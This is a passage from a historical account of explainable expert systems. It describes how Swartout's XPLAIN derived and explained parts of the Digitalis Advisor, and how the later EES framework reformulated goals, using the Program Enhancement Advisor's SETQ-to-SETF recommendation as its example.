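      - Reduce the dose: multiply it by a constant
      - Maintain the dose: set the output equal to the input
    - If serum potassium is decreased, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it
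      - Determine whether potassium is decreased: compare its level with a threshold
      - Reduce the dose: multiply it by a different constant
      - Maintain the dose: set the output equal to the input

The lowest entries use built-in operations, such as comparing two numbers, multiplying them or storing a value, which together make up the advisor. XPLAIN can't explain these operations any further, though Swartout thought this would rarely matter because they are so simple. In the run he traces in his thesis, the program writer began at "anticipate digitalis toxicity" because Swartout was deriving only that part of the advisor.

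The principle for "increased" findings produces a test for a level above a threshold, and the principle for "decreased" findings produces a test for a level below one. In Swartout's examples, the thresholds are 11 for calcium and 3.4 for potassium. Cardiomyopathy has no level to measure, so the program writer uses a more general principle and produces code that asks the user whether the condition is present.

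The same process creates the questions that the advisor asks the physician. The principle for testing potassium requires a potassium level, but the goal "determine whether potassium is decreased" doesn't provide one, so the program writer adds an instruction to ask the physician for it. This request therefore appears in the tree beneath the goal of anticipating toxicity.

All the reductions come from one principle, which the program writer applies to each finding. The resulting methods differ only in their constants, and the program writer prompts the builder for any that the knowledge base lacks. Every procedure can use the same method to maintain the dose, because the reason for maintaining it doesn't affect how the program does so.

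The whole algorithm can be set out in eight steps:

1. Put the starting goal on a list of steps to refine.
2. Choose a step from the list. If refining one of them would rearrange the structure of the program, choose that one first.
3. Check whether the program writer has already produced a suitable method. If so, insert a call to it and go to step 8.
4. Otherwise, look for domain principles whose goals match the step. If several match, take the most specific, and check that its constraints hold.
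5. If the principle has a domain rationale, match it against the domain model. If there is no match, reject the principle.
6. Instantiate the prototype method once for each match. If there are several matches, put the copies into a structure that the program writer will combine later.
7. Place the new goals beneath the old one in the tree, and add those that need further work to the list. Built-in operations, variables and constants need none.
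8. Take the finished step off the list. Return to step 2 unless the list is empty.

The program writer can't undo a bad choice, and it gets stuck if it can't find a principle for a step. Swartout was studying explanation, so he deliberately left out backtracking, choosing between alternative implementations, and making the code efficient.

The program writer also can't revise a method it has already finished, although writing the Digitalis Advisor sometimes requires this. For example, nausea may be a sign of digitalis poisoning, but a physician can't interpret it without knowing whether the patient felt sick before the first dose. The advisor should therefore ask about nausea in the first session, but the need for this question becomes apparent only when the program writer gets to the later session, in which the advisor judges the drug's effects. Swartout lists revising finished methods among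 the needs that his program writer could not yet meet.

### When a patient has both findings

Each procedure handles one finding, and neither specifies what to do for a patient who has both high calcium and low potassium. According to Swartout, one finding might "cover" for the other, so that the program should make a single reduction whether one or both are present. Or each finding might call for its own reduction, as is the case for digitalis.

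The program writer treats the choice as another goal to refine. It places the instantiated procedures in a temporary structure called a *split-join*, then looks for a principle that can turn the structure into runnable code. The principle it finds puts the procedures in sequence. The second check takes the dose produced by the first as its input, so a patient with both findings gets two reductions.

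This arrangement makes medical sense only if neither finding causes the other and their effects are additive. The program writer checks both conditions in the domain model. If high calcium caused the low potassium, a patient with both would have one underlying problem, and two reductions would count it twice. If having both findings were no worse than having one, there would be no reason to reduce the dose a second time. This additivity test compares the findings with each other, whereas the earlier one compared each finding with digitalis.

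The final output is a dose "adjusted for" the condition of the heart muscle, potassium and calcium, and the program writer also confirms that the sequence includes a check for each of them.

The last constraint concerns arithmetic, because a series of reductions could produce a negative dose if each subtracted a fixed amount. The following figures are illustrative, except for the multiplication for a single finding, which comes from one of Swartout's examples.

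| Findings present | Subtracting 0.10 for each | Multiplying by 0.8 for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Three | −0.05 | 0.128 |

A program that multiplies the dose by positive constants below one doesn't need the extra step at the end that a subtracting program would need to catch negative doses, however many findings the patient has. The principle for the split-join therefore restricts how the program writer may refine the goals beneath it. For each "reduce the dose" and "maintain the dose" goal, the program writer must find a principle whose label shows that it multiplies the dose or leaves it unchanged, and it reserves that principle for when it reaches the goal. Step 2 of the algorithm gives priority to steps that rearrange the program because they can limit the choices available later.

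Multiplication prevents an impossible dose, but the dose could still be too small to help the patient. The additivity test also doesn't determine how large the second reduction should be. The model supports giving less digitalis to a patient with both findings than to a patient with one. But whether the dose should be 0.16 or 0.18 depends on constants that the builder enters, and the model's causal links can't justify those constants because the links have no strengths.

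### Using the same model to assess toxicity

Once the patient has taken the drug, the advisor must also judge whether signs of poisoning have appeared. To derive this part of the program, Swartout extended the causal model with the signs that increased digitalis can produce. One link runs from increased automaticity to premature ventricular contractions (PVCs), which are early extra heartbeats. For anticipating toxicity, the program writer looks for other causes that lead to the same danger as digitalis, while for assessing toxicity it follows the links from digitalis to the signs a physician can observe.

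The cardiologists whom Swartout consulted sorted these signs by how specifically they point to digitalis. A highly specific sign is strong evidence of poisoning, while a non-specific one has many other possible causes. He added these labels to the model and wrote a principle with the goal "assess *specific* findings of *drug* toxicity", where *specific* is a variable that can stand for highly specific, moderately specific or non-specific. The program writer uses the principle three times, once for each class. For the highly specific class, it finds three disturbances of heart rhythm in the model and produces code to assess each.

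The advisor then combines the results for the three classes into a single score:

*C* = 4*H* + 2*M* + *N*

Here *H*, *M* and *N* are the assessments of the highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific signs. For example, if *H* and *M* were both 1 and *N* were 0, the score would be 6.

For most signs, the derived code asks whether the sign is present and records 1 or 0. Swartout gave PVCs their own principle because the physician has to compare the patient's current number with that patient's usual number. When the program writer reaches the goal of assessing PVCs, both the general principle and the PVC principle match, and it uses the PVC principle because it is more specific. In one example, the resulting code compares the number of PVCs with a baseline of 5. A builder can add an exception like this without changing the general method.

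The same rule helps to word questions sensibly. The general way to get a variable's value is to ask "What is the value of x?", but for a variable that can only be true or false, a more specific principle can produce "Is x present?"

Swartout first tried a more ambitious version, which he describes in his thesis. The program writer would follow the causal links downwards from digitalis and produce code to combine the findings at each level of the network. For example, the code would combine assessments of PVCs and similar signs into an assessment of automaticity, which would then help determine the overall toxicity. The program was to ask about the warning signs of ventricular fibrillation rather than the fibrillation itself, because a patient in untreated fibrillation dies within about five minutes and no doctor would stop to enter it at a terminal.

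Stephen Pauker, the cardiologist on the project, was uncomfortable with this plan because it did not match how he reasoned about his own patients. He looked for signs in the three classes, as the original Advisor did. Swartout abandoned the causal version partway through and moved to the three-class version. He changed the domain model only by labeling the signs by specificity, but he had to revise the principles more extensively. Swartout had expected this, since the medical facts were the same and only their use had changed.

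The episode is good evidence that builders can revise the facts and the methods separately. It also shows that a derivation can't establish whether the methods are good medicine. The program writer would presumably have derived the causal version too if Swartout had finished the principles for it, but Pauker used his judgement to rule that version out.

Swartout was encouraged that the program writer's algorithm needed no change to handle assessing toxicity, which looks quite different from adjusting a dose in advance. He also argued that the principle for anticipating toxicity would work for a number of other drugs if a builder supplied new domain models. This is plausible because the principle contains nothing specific to digitalis, but all his worked examples use digitalis.

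### Why the specification grows during the derivation

Other automatic programming systems of the time generally needed a complete specification of what a program must do before they could start, but XPLAIN starts with much less. The goal of anticipating toxicity specifies a dose as input and an adjusted dose as output. It doesn't specify which findings the program must check for. The program writer determines those later, by matching the domain rationale against the model.

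The requirements for the toxicity code also depend on the choice of principle. The three-class principle requires the code to score the signs by their specificity, whereas the causal version would have required it to assess automaticity and conduction separately and then combine the results. Nobody could have written out these requirements in full before choosing a principle, so Swartout describes the specification and the implementation as intertwined.

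This makes the advisor easier to extend. A builder can add a fact to the domain model without working out where the program will use it, then run the program writer again. For example, the old Advisor checked for hypoxemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, but XPLAIN did not. According to Swartout, adding the appropriate causal links would be enough to include it. The program writer would then find another match for the toxicity principle and, if the new link passed the tests, add a check to the sequence and record the reason for it.

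The disadvantage is that a missing fact can go unnoticed. If the model has no link from hypoxemia to automaticity, the program writer produces an advisor that doesn't check for hypoxemia, and nothing in the derivation shows that the check is missing. If a fixed specification listed every sensitivity, a reviewer could compare the finished program with it.

### The myxedema correction

Writing the facts down separately also revealed a medical mistake in the old Advisor, which classed myxedema, the thyroid deficiency, as a sensitivity like high calcium or low potassium. When Swartout prepared the domain model and principle for XPLAIN, he realised that myxedema was not causally additive with the other sensitivities, so it would fail one of the tests for putting the reductions in sequence.

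Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so more of the drug builds up in the body from the same doses. It is therefore not a sensitivity like low potassium, which makes a patient react more strongly to a given amount of digitalis. The advisor should account for myxedema by lowering the excretion rate in its *pharmacokinetic model*, which calculates how much of the drug is in the body over time. He came to a similar view of advanced age, which the old Advisor also treated as a sensitivity.

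The old program was right to reduce the dose, which may be why the mistake in how it did so had survived. Its code didn't state how myxedema affected the patient, so it contained no claim that could be contradicted. XPLAIN required its builder to state this explicitly, but Swartout reports that he notice the problem himself while preparing the knowledge, and resolved it from the literature. If he had wrongly labelled myxedema as additive, the program writer would have used that label to derive the same mistake and attached a justification to it.

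### The parts that were never re-implemented

XPLAIN derived the code that adjusts a dose for sensitivities and the code that scores toxicity. Swartout describes these as major portions of the old Advisor. To finish the program, he would still have needed:

- routines to assess whether the drug was helping the patient;
- domain principles for changing the dose in response to the toxic and therapeutic assessments;
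- various utility functions for gathering data, and the pharmacokinetic model.

The derived code could therefore lower a dose for low potassium and recognise signs of poisoning, but it couldn't use those signs to recommend the next dose. Swartout expected a fair amount of programming but no major conceptual difficulties. That seems reasonable for the first item, which he expected to closely resemble the toxicity routines, but less certain for the second, because adjusting the dose means weighing benefit against harm, and none of his published principles involved that.

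In his thesis, Swartout expected to write the pharmacokinetic model and the utility functions by hand in the programming language Lisp, as the builders of the old Advisor had done. XPLAIN allowed a program to mix handwritten and derived parts, and it could translate both into English. But handwritten parts have no derivation, so the program could describe their calculations but not justify them. The corrected adjustment for myxedema belongs in this handwritten part of the advisor.

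## How the design record becomes an answer

When a physician asks the finished advisor a question, XPLAIN's English generator has to find the part of the design record that answers it. The generator starts from the step the advisor is currently carrying out.

### Answering "why?" about potassium

The advisor asks for the patient's serum potassium, and the physician types "why?" instead of a number. In the example that Swartout gives, the answer has four sentences, of which only the first keeps its original wording here:

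1. "The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity."
2. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may bring on ventricular fibrillation.
3. A higher level of digitalis also increases automaticity.
4. Thus, if the advisor observes low potassium, it reduces the dose of digitalis on that account.

To produce this, the generator must find which step the advisor has reached. The interpreter that runs the advisor keeps a *control stack*, a list of the procedures it has started but not finished, each beneath the one that called it. At the bottom is the built-in operation that asks the user for a value. Starting the explanation there would be useless, so the generator works upwards, skipping steps labelled unsuitable for this reader and built-in operations nested inside other built-in operations. For the potassium question, it stops at the step that checks for low potassium and reduces the dose.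 Swartout calls this stopping point the *current description level*.

The generator takes the first sentence from the name of the procedure directly above that step, "anticipate digitalis toxicity". It then looks up the principle that the program writer used to refine this higher goal. If the principle had a domain rationale, the current step must come from one of the rationale's matches, and the record contains that match and the causal path behind it. The generator puts the rationale into English with the variables filled in to produce the second and third sentences. The last sentence describes the step itself.

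XPLAIN can turn these structures into English with simple routines because its names for procedures and variables are built from parts. The name of a procedure might consist of "assess", "level" and "digitalis", with markers for how they are related. A short routine for each kind of marker turns the name into "assess the level of digitalis". For a causal path, XPLAIN writes "A causes B, which causes C" and starts a new sentence if the path is longer. It writes "may cause" where the domain model records only a possibility, which is why the claim about fibrillation in the second sentence is tentative. Swartout described the generator as an engineering effort and credited the better explanations mainly to the design record.

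The physician gets this answer before entering a value, so it justifies the check, not any particular dose. In the example, the physician then enters 3.7, which is above the threshold of 3.4, so the check does not change the dose.

### The shorter answer about calcium

The advisor next asks for serum calcium, and the physician types "why?" again. The answer opens the same way but then states only that high calcium "also causes increased automaticity". Its last sentence gives the reduction for high calcium and adds "as with decreased serum potassium" in brackets. XPLAIN leaves out ventricular fibrillation and the effect of digitalis on automaticity because the potassium answer covered them.

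According to Swartout's thesis, the generator keeps a list of the causal links it has described. If a new link leads to the same state as one on the list, the generator inserts "also". If it has already described the rest of a path, it stops there. Both rules affected the potassium answer. Its third sentence stops at automaticity because the second sentence had already traced the path from there to fibrillation.

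With canned text, someone would have had to write this shorter answer in advance. Under the same rules, a physician who asks about calcium without first asking about potassium should get the full account.

But the list records what XPLAIN has printed, which the physician may not have read or understood. A physician who skimmed the potassium answer will get a calcium answer that omits the danger.

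### Asking "why?" a second time

After each answer, the advisor repeats its question. If the physician types "why?" again, the generator moves up one level in the control stack and goes through the same stages from there.

Swartout illustrates this with the part of the advisor that assesses toxicity. The advisor asks whether the patient shows paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block, a sudden fast rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart that only partly reaches the lower ones. When the physician first asks "why?", XPLAIN answers that it is assessing the highly specific findings of digitalis toxicity, and that increased digitalis may cause this rhythm, which is one of them. It omits the usual last sentence, that the system therefore assesses this rhythm, because the physician can tell that from the question.

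When the user asks "why?" a second time, XPLAIN answers that it is assessing digitalis toxicity and that one step is to assess the highly specific findings. This answer gives no medical reason and is much like what the old Advisor would have printed. According to Swartout, the principle behind the higher procedure had no domain rationale, so the generator had no matched facts to put into English. XPLAIN has no record of why cardiologists find the three classes of signs a good way to judge toxicity.

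The physician can also type "overview" to see the steps of the procedure mentioned in the last answer. For the highly specific findings, XPLAIN lists three heart rhythms to assess and a final step that combines the results. It then adds what the combined result is for, because a physician is unlikely to recognize that an "assessment of the highly specific findings" is useful. It would not add this for a drug dose, since a physician already knows what a dose is for.

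### Viewpoints

Someone maintaining the advisor may need details that the generator leaves out for physicians, so XPLAIN labels individual steps with *viewpoints* that indicate who should see them. The examples use the label "computer-viewpoint" for steps that exist mainly because a computer is doing the work.

The generator has a list of viewpoints to include and another of viewpoints to exclude. It describes any step whose label is on the include list. If the label is only on the exclude list, it leaves the step out. It always describes a step that has no label.

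For a physician, the exclude list contains "computer-viewpoint", so the question about the fast heart rhythm gets the medical answer above. Without that label on the list, the answer to the same "why?" is that the advisor sets the rhythm's assessment to 1 if its status is "present" and to 0 otherwise. A maintainer trying to find out why a score came out wrong would want this second answer.

Builders label the steps of a principle's prototype method with viewpoints, and the program writer copies the labels along with the steps. For example, the method for anticipating toxicity maintains the dose if the finding is absent. This step only passes the same number on, and according to Swartout's thesis, a computer-viewpoint label keeps it out of the English, so the potassium answer doesn't mention what happens if potassium is normal. Because the label belongs to the principle, one label covers the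 potassium, calcium and heart muscle checks, and it would also cover a hypoxemia check if a builder added the causal links for one. Without a program writer, somebody would have to label the step separately in every check, including any written later.

A badly chosen label would spread just as widely, and could hide a medically important step from physicians wherever the program writer had used the principle. XPLAIN also cannot work out which viewpoint suits a particular reader. Someone has to set the lists, and Swartout left the choice as an open problem.

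### Three accounts of the same method

A physician may want to know how the advisor anticipates toxicity in general. Swartout compares three ways of explaining this.

The old Advisor described the method, "check sensitivities", in seven steps. Six have the form "I check sensitivity due to calcium", one each for calcium, potassium, heart muscle damage, hypoxemia, thyroid function and advanced age. The seventh is "I compute the factor of alteration". A physician learns which conditions the program checks, but not what it does when it finds one.

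XPLAIN can also translate the code that the program writer produced. The result has three steps, one for each finding in its model, each saying that the system reduces the dose if the finding exists. This tells the physician what the program will do, but the steps are nearly identical, and Swartout thought this version even more verbose than the old one. It still gives no reason for choosing these three findings.

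The program writer picked them out by matching the domain rationale against the model, so XPLAIN can supply the reason by explaining the principle instead of the code. The result can be paraphrased as follows:

> The system considers cases in which a finding causes a dangerous deviation that increased digitalis also causes. If the finding exists, the system reduces the dose of digitalis. The findings considered are high calcium, low potassium and cardiomyopathy.

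To write this, the generator fills in only the drug, the one variable that the original goal had fixed. It leaves the finding and the dangerous deviation as general terms, describes the prototype method, and then lists the findings that matched.

Only this last account explains what makes something a sensitivity. It gives physicians a test they can apply to conditions the program doesn't cover. Suppose a patient has hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), and the physician knows that this also increases automaticity. The physician can see from the list of findings that the advisor doesn't check for hypoxemia, and from the first sentence that it probably should. The same physician might have noticed that an item was missing from the old Advisor's list, but the list would have given no reason to add it.

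However, the program writer's test also required the effects of the finding and the drug to be additive, which the account leaves out. Taken literally, the test in the account would even include myxedema, which lets digitalis build up in the body. Swartout no longer counted myxedema as a sensitivity, but a physician could not learn that from XPLAIN.

The account also omits automaticity, so a physician who wants the mechanism still has to ask "why?" about a particular finding. Swartout warned that the generator does not identify which term a domain rationale defines. This did little harm when "sensitivity" was the only term to define, but he expected trouble in a field where one principle had to define several terms.

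### One patient's dose

XPLAIN can also explain what the advisor did for a particular patient. As the advisor runs, the interpreter can save a record of each procedure, including the values of its variables before and after. The generator describes these records much as it describes methods, but it uses the past tense and mentions only the branch the advisor took.

In Swartout's example, the patient has a healthy heart muscle and a normal potassium level, but a calcium level of 13. The dose before any adjustment is 0.25.

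| Check | Result | Dose after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomyopathy | Absent | 0.25 |
| Low potassium | Absent | 0.25 |
| High calcium | Present, because 13 is greater than the threshold of 11 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

XPLAIN explains this in layers. The top layer reports the outcome of each check and the final dose of 0.20. A second explanation gives the comparison of 13 with 11, and a third gives the multiplication as a formula:

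*D*₂ = *D*₁ × *C*

Here *D*₁ is the dose before the adjustment for calcium, *D*₂ is the dose after it, and *C* is the reduction constant of 0.8. A physician can compare the calcium level with the patient's chart, question the threshold, and repeat the arithmetic. The constant is harder to question, because the only justification XPLAIN can give for it is that a builder entered it.

A physician would have found it awkward to reach these layers. Swartout heads each example with a question in English, such as "How did you reduce the dose for increased serum calcium?", but XPLAIN actually received a command in its programming language with the number of the recorded event. In the examples, only short requests such as "why?" and "overview" could be typed at the advisor's own prompts.

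### The toxicity score

XPLAIN uses mathematical notation for arithmetic because formulas written out in English are long and often ambiguous. For example, "four times the first assessment plus the second" could mean 4*a* + *b* or 4(*a* + *b*). When asked how the advisor combines the signs of toxicity, XPLAIN prints the scoring formula in symbols, with a list of what each symbol stands for. With the weights filled in, the formula is *C* = 4*H* + 2*M* + *N*.

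A sample consultation in Swartout's thesis gives some values to work with. The patient has none of the three highly specific rhythms, so *H* is 0. The patient has three PVCs (early extra heartbeats), below the baseline of 5, but does have "salvos", or runs, of them, which count as a moderately specific sign. If that makes *M* equal to 1, and the patient also has enough non-specific signs to make *N* equal to 1, the score is:

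*C* = (4 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3

A patient with *H* equal to 1 and no other signs would score 4. With these values, the highly specific class counts for more than the other two together. Because it is stronger evidence, it should have the largest weight, but that doesn't justify making the weight exactly twice the second-largest. XPLAIN prints the weights without giving reasons for them.

XPLAIN gives a better explanation when the physician asks why the advisor needs the number of PVCs. The explanation is that digitalis increases automaticity, which may cause more PVCs, and that these are a moderately specific finding. The physician can therefore get a causal reason for checking a sign, but not for how much the sign adds to the score.

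### What XPLAIN could not explain

Swartout lists several questions that XPLAIN could not answer. It could not explain the constraints on its principles, such as the requirement that sensitivities be additive before the advisor makes more than one reduction. He had concentrated on medical users and thought the constraints belonged more to the computer's side of the work. On reflection, he found this "not entirely correct", because whether two conditions make each other worse is a medical question. A physician treating someone with both high calcium and low potassium has good reason to ask why the advisor lowered the dose twice. XPLAIN had checked the relevant constraint while deriving the program but could not put it into English.

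XPLAIN also could not clear up confusion about words, such as the doubt in the 1979 trials over what "stable" kidney function meant. Its own answers use words that may need explaining, such as "automaticity".

XPLAIN could draw on the domain model only to justify a step of the program. A student could not ask about the causes of fibrillation apart from such a step, or ask, "How does the system take increased calcium into account?" Swartout thought support for the second question would be fairly easy to add. XPLAIN would need an index from each fact in the model to the places where the program writer had used it, and could then display the code at each place.

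Another limit is that the printed recommendation looks as exact about the time of a dose as about its size, even when the exact time matters little. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the advisor recommends no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. A nurse who followed this exactly would wake the patient at two in the morning. Most physicians would give the drug earlier and let the patient sleep, because digitalis stays in the body for a long time and a few hours make little difference.

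A builder could add a rule against giving drugs at night. Swartout worried that a program with enough such rules would eventually contain more about hospital routine than about digitalis. He preferred to have the advisor state how much its advice could vary without harm and leave the timing to the people on the ward. The causal model would not have been enough for this, since it does not include how quickly the effects of a dose wear off.

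### Older versions as deliberate simplifications

XPLAIN could leave things out by using viewpoints or describing a more general level, but it never deliberately misstated how the advisor worked. Swartout pointed out that good teachers sometimes do so at first, giving an account that is wrong but easy to follow and correcting it once the student understands it. He called such accounts "white lies" and suggested taking them from a program's own history.

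His example is the adjustment for low potassium. The old Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold. A later version increased the reduction as potassium fell further. The later rule is more accurate, but the threshold is easier to understand, so an explanation might start with the threshold and then describe what the program does.

For this, the program writer would have to keep its old programs and record where each new version differed and whether a new principle or a changed domain model caused the difference. Swartout never built this. His thesis notes that the version with the sliding reduction was a separate program by his colleague Bill Long, which could not justify itself.

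The threshold account alone would fail Moore and Paris's standard of fidelity because it describes reasoning the program no longer uses. How much this matters depends on the patient. The table below compares the two rules for a starting dose of 0.25. All figures except the threshold of 3.4 are invented. The fixed rule multiplies the dose by 0.8, and the sliding rule reduces it by 4 percent for every 0.1 below the threshold.

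| Serum potassium | Dose under the fixed rule | Dose under the sliding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

At 2.9 the simplification does no harm to the dose. At 3.3 it would lead a physician to expect 0.20 and suspect a fault on seeing 0.24. At 2.4 it would dangerously suggest to a physician that a severe potassium shortage calls for no more caution than a mild one.

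The full proposal includes the correction, and a physician who reads both parts gets a faithful account. But the first part looks complete, so a physician in a hurry has no obvious reason to ask for the second and may miss the correction.

Both rules at least rest on the same medical reason, that low potassium increases automaticity. In this respect the threshold account is safer than telling students that bacteria "eat glucose", which is a false reason. The recorded differences could also make it safer than a simplification written as canned text. XPLAIN could run both versions on the patient's data and offer the simpler explanation only if the doses agreed, although Swartout did not propose this check.

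He proposed another use for the old versions that doesn't compromise fidelity. A physician who last used the advisor when it had the fixed rule might enter a slightly low potassium level and wonder why the reduction is so much smaller than before. XPLAIN could describe the old rule, make clear that it is no longer used, and explain what replaced it and why.

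## Plans and reformulated goals in the Explainable Expert Systems framework

XPLAIN's program writer could not continue when it found no principle for a goal. Some of XPLAIN's terms had no definition of their own and took their meaning from the context. For example, "sensitivity" took its meaning from the principle for anticipating toxicity. Users could also ask only a few kinds of question. These shortcomings led Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore to design the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework in 1985.

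Neches, Swartout and Moore also wanted to make expert systems easier to maintain. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, they argued that explanations were poor and maintenance was difficult because builders did not explicitly represent the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported the work through its Strategic Computing Initiative.

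Paris lists three flaws of ordinary expert systems that EES was meant to correct:

- Their rules mix facts about the field, methods for solving problems and definitions of terms. This makes explanations confusing and the rules hard to change.
- They have no design record, because builders combine general facts and methods into specific rules without writing down the reasoning.
- Their explanation techniques are limited. Most print templates or canned text, and cannot clarify an answer that the user has not understood.

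XPLAIN had already made much progress on the first two problems. EES went further by representing goals and methods in a new way, and it addressed the third problem with a separate component that plans explanations as parts of a conversation.

### Concepts, plans and goals

*Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991) describes the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA) as the main test case for EES. PEA asks whether the user wants a Common Lisp program to be easier to read or easier to maintain, then recommends changes of style without trying to work out what the program is for.

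PEA's domain model consists of *concepts*, arranged from general to specific, and *roles*, which relate one concept to another. For example, a *transformation* is a change that PEA might recommend. It has two roles, a left-hand side for the piece of code to be replaced and a right-hand side for its replacement. EES provides the most general concepts, such as "decomposable object", as a foundation for models of any field. Some of these come from a vocabulary designed for generating English, so the model already contains many of the distinctions that an explanation has to express.

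EES represents the general methods of a field as *plans*. Each plan has a *capability description*, which gives the goal the plan can achieve, and a *method*, which gives the steps. One of PEA's plans can be paraphrased like this, with the variable in italics:

- **Capability description:** enhance a *characteristic* of a program.
- **Method:** apply the transformations that enhance that *characteristic* to the program.

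The two parts of an EES plan correspond to the goal and the prototype method of an XPLAIN principle. A plan has nothing that corresponds to the domain rationale, the pattern that XPLAIN matched against the model to find the relevant facts. In EES, facts enter the derivation mainly when the program writer restates a goal.

The program writer must be able to interpret a goal to restate it without changing its meaning, so EES builds goals from the concepts in the domain model. Swartout and Gil explain the advantage in *EXPECT* (1996), using a later framework of the same name that extends EES. In most programming languages, a function's name is only a string of characters, so a function called "clear-screen" would run just as well under any other name. In EXPECT, a goal consists of a verb, such as "evaluate", and slots for the things involved, such as a particular transport plan.

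Swartout and Gil chose to express goals as verbs because people use verbs to describe what they are doing when they talk through a problem. These goals are also easy to put into English. Many planning programs instead describe a goal as a state to bring about, such as the screen being clear.

The program uses the definitions of concepts to help find a suitable plan. Suppose a model for military transport defines an *airlift movement* as any movement whose destination is an airport, and an *express movement* as a movement to an airport that takes less than a day. A component called a *classifier* infers from these definitions that every express movement is an airlift movement. A plan for evaluating airlift movements would then also match the goal of evaluating an express movement. According to Paris, EES was the first system to arrange its plans in a hierarchy and use a classifier to match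 them with goals.

### Specialization and the three reformulations

When a goal matches a plan, the program writer fills in the plan's variables, a step Paris calls *specialization*. In a program for diagnosing computer networks, for example, a plan might have the capability "diagnose faulty *component*". The goal "diagnose faulty DECserver" matches this because a DECserver, a piece of network equipment, is a kind of component. The program writer replaces *component* with "DECserver" throughout the method and records the substitution. XPLAIN filled in its principles in much the same way.

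A variable can also stand for the result that a goal asks for. For example, EXPECT has a plan for finding the unloading time of a shipment. The same plan matches a goal that asks for the emergency unloading time, because the model classes this as a kind of unloading time. The program puts the narrower term into the plan's steps, so the plan computes the emergency unloading time.

If no plan matches, the EES program writer tries *reformulation*, which replaces the goal with one or more goals that are equivalent to the original and for which it may have plans. Paris describes three of the several kinds of reformulation.

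A *covering* reformulation divides a goal about a whole class into goals about its subclasses. It preserves the original goal's meaning only if the subclasses together include every member of the class. For example, a program could replace "review the patient's medicines" with "review the prescribed medicines" and "review the medicines bought without a prescription" if every medicine belongs to one group or the other. If the patient also takes tablets borrowed from a relative, the program could achieve both new goals without achieving the original one. The subclasses can overlap, but the program may then do some work twice.

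An *individualization* reformulation replaces a goal about a set with a separate goal for each member. For example, "evaluate the symptoms" becomes "evaluate symptom 1", "evaluate symptom 2" and so on. The program writer needs a complete list of the members, and doing the task for each member must accomplish it for the set. Individualization would not work for "find the most serious symptom", because that goal requires comparing symptoms.

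A *redescription* reformulation expresses the goal in different terms, using a definition in the domain model. The two descriptions must apply to exactly the same things. "Monitor the patients with hypercalcemia" can become "monitor the patients with high blood calcium", because hypercalcemia means high blood calcium. Changing it to "monitor the patients with abnormal blood calcium" would not be a redescription, because it would add patients whose calcium is low.

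The program writer depends on the domain model for all of these conditions. It can find a statement that two subclasses cover a class, but it cannot check whether the builder's statement is correct.

### From "enhance maintainability" to "replace SETQ with SETF"

One of PEA's recommendations is to replace the Lisp command SETQ with SETF. SETQ assigns a value to a variable, such as *x*, while SETF can also assign one to any storage location that an access function picks out, such as the first element of a list.

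In PEA's domain model, a *simple variable* is a storage location named by a symbol, and a *generalized variable* is one named by an access function. In the model, SETQ can assign a value to a simple variable, and SETF can assign one to a generalized variable.

PEA's overall goal is to enhance a program. Its first step is to ask the user which characteristic to enhance, and the design history, EES's version of XPLAIN's refinement structure, has a branch for each answer. The program writer derives the maintainability branch as follows:

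1. **Specialization.** The goal "enhance maintainability" matches the plan for enhancing a characteristic, because the model classes maintainability as a kind of characteristic. The plan's method produces the goal "apply transformations that enhance maintainability".
2. **Covering.** No plan matches this goal. The model states that *local* and *distributed* transformations together cover all transformations, so the program writer divides the goal in two: "apply local transformations that enhance maintainability" and "apply distributed transformations that enhance maintainability".
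3. **Redescription.** No plan matches the goal about local transformations either. The model defines a maintainability-enhancing transformation as one whose right-hand side has a more general use than its left-hand side. The goal becomes "apply local transformations whose right-hand side has a more general use than their left-hand side".
4. **Individualization.** PEA has no plan for applying a whole set of transformations. The model contains a SETQ-to-SETF transformation, with SETQ on the left and SETF on the right, and another that replaces RPLACA, a command for changing the first element of a list, with SETF. The program writer creates a goal for each.
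5. **Specialization.** "Apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation" matches a plan for applying a local transformation. The plan goes through the user's program one expression at a time and applies the transformation wherever its left-hand side matches. It can do this because the model gives every transformation a left-hand and a right-hand side.

If the user's program contains `(setq x 1)`, PEA therefore recommends `(setf x 1)`.

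The covering step is useful because PEA searches for the two kinds of transformation differently. It can check a single expression to determine whether a local transformation applies, but it must check several places in the program for a distributed one.

The redescription step provides the reason for the recommendation. The model already lists SETQ-to-SETF as a maintainability-enhancing transformation, so the program writer could apparently have gone straight to individualization and produced the same advice. But the design history would then not have shown why the transformation is on the list, which is that SETF has the more general use.

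For each step, the design history records the kind of reformulation, the parts of the domain model that the program writer used, and how general terms became specific ones.

The definition in the redescription step excludes changes that make a program easier to maintain in ways other than the one it specifies. For example, a programmer might replace CAR and CDR, which return the two parts of a Lisp list cell, with named functions for the fields of a record. This can make maintenance easier because a later change to the data may affect only the record's definition. But each named function has a narrower use than CAR, so this replacement doesn't seem to meet PEA's definition. Paris mentions it only as an example of a distributed transformation, and PEA may have recommended it for readability instead.

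### The bare rule, and users who disagree with it

A conventional version of PEA would have a set of rules for each characteristic, and each rule would pair a piece of bad style with a better alternative. The rules for maintainability would include "replace SETQ with SETF". This version would give the same advice about `(setq x 1)`, but it couldn't justify the advice because the rule, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, leaves out the reason.

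Paris acknowledges in a footnote that some readers and users may not think this replacement makes a program easier to maintain. Their objection is reasonable, since the two commands do the same thing for a variable such as *x*, and a programmer might prefer SETQ because it shows at a glance that the code is changing an ordinary variable. Paris says that seeing the rationale is "critical" in such cases because it helps the user understand why the system made the recommendation.

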